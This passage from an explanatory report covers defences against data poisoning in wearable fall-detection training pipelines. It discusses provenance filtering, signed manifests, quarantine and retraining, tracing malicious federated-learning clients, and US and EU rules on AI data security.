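The filter cannot isolate an insider who alters ten records in every wearable's data. Dropping one wearable's data removes 1% of the false records and 1% of all records, so the poison fraction stays the same. Grouping records by the account that last changed them may work better. If the provenance includes that account, all 1,000 altered records fall into one group.

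Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) find in *UTrace* that, in an idealised setting, removing one data owner at a time fails completely if two owners hold the same poison, because whichever owner the trainer removes, the other's copy does the same harm. The trainer could remove several sources at once, but the example fleet has 4,950 pairs of wearables and 161,700 groups of three.

The filter also relies on correct source records. If an attacker signs false data with an honest wearer's key, the filter will remove that wearer's data. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that attackers cannot forge provenance. They suggest that each sensor sign its readings with a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences, which makes it very hard to copy.

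Correct provenance can help even when the measurements are misleading. In one example, a factory releases a pollutant beside its own sensors on days when the city's air is good, so that a model learns to treat the pollutant as harmless. The sensors work properly and sign what they measure. Grouping the records by factory still gives the regulator a chance to find the harmful source.

The filter can also miss a backdoor. Excluding the wearable that sent the poisoned data doesn't improve the model's score on ordinary trusted records, so the filter keeps that wearable's data. The comparison can work if the trusted set contains examples with the trigger, but the trainer may not know the trigger until someone has used it.

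Honest people with unusual movements can fail this test, as they can with robust aggregation. Removing the data of a wearer who uses a walking frame may raise accuracy if the trusted set contains no falls by people who use one. The trusted set therefore needs to represent everyone who will use the detector.

### Signed manifests

Provenance is useful only if an attacker cannot change it undetected. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, a Microsoft system that extends an earlier one for authenticating photos, audio and video. VAMP gives each data set a manifest, a small file containing an identifier, hashes of the data and labels, and pointers to the manifests of anything used to make the data set.

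Whoever creates the data set signs its manifest with a private key, and a certificate links that key to the signer's identity. VAMP treats the training software and the finished model the same way, and can also cover the test data. Before training, the cloud trainer checks the signatures, recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the manifests.

If someone changes a single label from "fall" to "no fall" after the signing, the hashes no longer match. A single hash for the whole data set shows only that something has changed, but VAMP can also hash the data in chunks to narrow the search. If each chunk held 1,000 of the fleet's 100,000 records, the trainer would have only 1,000 to inspect.

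VAMP's pointers connect each model to its training data, and each fine-tuned model to the model it started from. In an edge-to-cloud system, this chain could start earlier, with the wearable signing each reading. The edge node would sign the label together with the reading's hash, and the cloud trainer would sign the finished collection. The trainer could then trace a wrong label to the edge node rather than to the wearable.

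A signature alone does not reliably show when someone signed, because the signer's computer clock may be set wrong. VAMP can therefore write each manifest, or its hash, to a distributed ledger that preserves the order of publication. This makes it harder to pass off a new version of the data as the original.

As with signed sensor readings, a valid signature shows where the data came from but not whether they are true. If an edge labeler marks real falls as "no fall" before signing, the data will still pass every check. Stokes and colleagues describe VAMP as protection against one class of data poisoning. They also assume that all the system's computers and software tools are secure, so they don't consider an insider who controls the machine that creates the manifests. They built a working web service but report no test against an attacker.

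Detailed provenance can also reveal information about the wearers. A source filter does not need their names, because a random identifier that stays the same for each device is enough to group its records. The readings alone can still identify a person by their gait.

### Quarantine and retraining

A cloud trainer who suspects a source can quarantine it by keeping its records but leaving them out of training. This preserves the evidence and lets the trainer restore the records if they turn out to be clean. Quarantine should also cover new records from the source, or the next training run will have the same problem.

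Quarantining poisoned records does not repair a model that has already trained on them. In central training, the surest repair is to retrain from the beginning without those records. If the trainer has saved earlier versions of the model and knows when the first poisoned record arrived, training can restart from the last version saved before then. If only the labels were false, correcting them may make the readings usable again.

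The repair also has to include anything derived from the poisoned data. If an edge node used a poisoned model to label new data, those labels are suspect even though the readings came from uncompromised wearables, and a filter that groups records only by wearable may miss them. With manifests like VAMP's, the trainer can follow the pointers from the bad data set to every model and data set that depends on it.

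Retraining a large model can take a lot of computation, so approximate unlearning instead adjusts the model's parameters to imitate one never trained on the bad records. Rose and colleagues point out that the approximation in two earlier tracing tools differs considerably from real retraining, and that an attacker can exploit the difference to avoid detection.

### Tracing in federated learning

A server in federated learning has no raw records to delete. It can exclude a client from future rounds, but the client's earlier updates have already influenced the shared model. Retraining from the start requires the remaining clients to take part again. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) mentions an alternative, FedRecover, which recovers a clean model without starting over.

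To find the malicious clients, Jia and colleagues begin with an input that the finished model has misclassified. During training, the server saves the shared model and the clients' updates from selected rounds. It can then calculate a score for each client *i*:

$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^{\top} g_t^{(i)}.$$

Here *x* is the misclassified input and *y* is the wrong answer the attacker wanted. The loss ℓ is small when the model gives that answer. *w_t* is the shared model in round *t*, *g* is the client's update and α is the step size. A client gets a high score if its updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

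Honest clients can score highly too. If the wrong answer is "fall", a wearer with many real falls will also have pushed the model towards "fall". The server therefore calculates a second score, keeping the same answer but replacing *x* with a random input. An honest wearer scores highly with either input, while an attacker scores highly mainly with *x*. In tests on five data sets, this method traced the malicious clients accurately and remained effective in many cases where defences during training had failed.

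For a model with a million four-byte parameters, storing the updates of 100 clients from 50 rounds takes 20 gigabytes. The server has to save these updates before anyone suspects an attack.

Some federated systems protect privacy with secure aggregation, which lets the server recover only the sum of the clients' updates. The server therefore cannot score each client separately. If it receives one sum for the 25 wearables behind each edge node, it may be able to trace an attack to one of these groups but not to a single wearable.

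UTrace traces errors to data owners in a related system where the data stay hidden. The owners split their data into secret shares and distribute them among several servers, which use secure multi-party computation to train a model together without any of them seeing the data. The servers use the same technique to trace an error, and reveal a score for each owner but not for individual records. Each score depends on the owner's most relevant records, because an average over all of them could hide a few poisoned ones.

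Rose and colleagues report that UTrace worked against ten attacks and coped with poison spread across several owners. It assumes that an attacker controls only a minority of the owners and that people report errors honestly, because a malicious report could incriminate an innocent owner.

### Government guidance and EU law

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from security agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) notice encourages defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance is advice and does not bind developers. Its main recommendations on provenance are to:

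- record where data came from and how they moved through the system, in a signed database that only allows additions;
- use hashes to check the data in storage and in transit;
- sign the original data, and have each person who revises them sign the revision;
- check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop training and audit the database if the check fails.

These measures would expose many changes made to data after collection, and they complement having a second person approve changes by staff. According to the NSA guidance, content credentials, a form of signed provenance for media, cannot show whether the content is true.

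It also recommends signatures that can resist attacks by quantum computers, but their size may be a problem for small sensors. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, a US standard of this kind, takes 2,420 bytes, while a four-second SmartFall window stored at two bytes per value takes only 768 bytes. A wearable could save space by signing one hash for a whole batch of windows.

Some of the other advice fits the evidence less well. The guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues' results suggest this may not stop a backdoor. The guidance also treats abrupt changes as a likelier sign of attack than gradual ones, although *Can't Boil This Frog* describes a gradual attack.

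The EU's AI Act will require developers of "high-risk" AI systems to have suitable practices for collecting data, documenting its origin, and labelling and cleaning it, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 10*. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Article 10 does not require a signature or source label for every record.

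Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's summary, *Article 15*, includes measures to prevent data and model poisoning.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as AI in employment, education or critical infrastructure. The National Law Review gives the original date for these systems as 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. A fall detector sold as a medical device could come under this later date, while an ordinary fitness tracker might not count as high-risk.

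According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment will also treat systems that meet certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. It moved machinery to a list of products that only a few of the AI Act's articles cover, so Articles 10 and 15 will not apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of machinery.

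Most high-risk systems on the market before these dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
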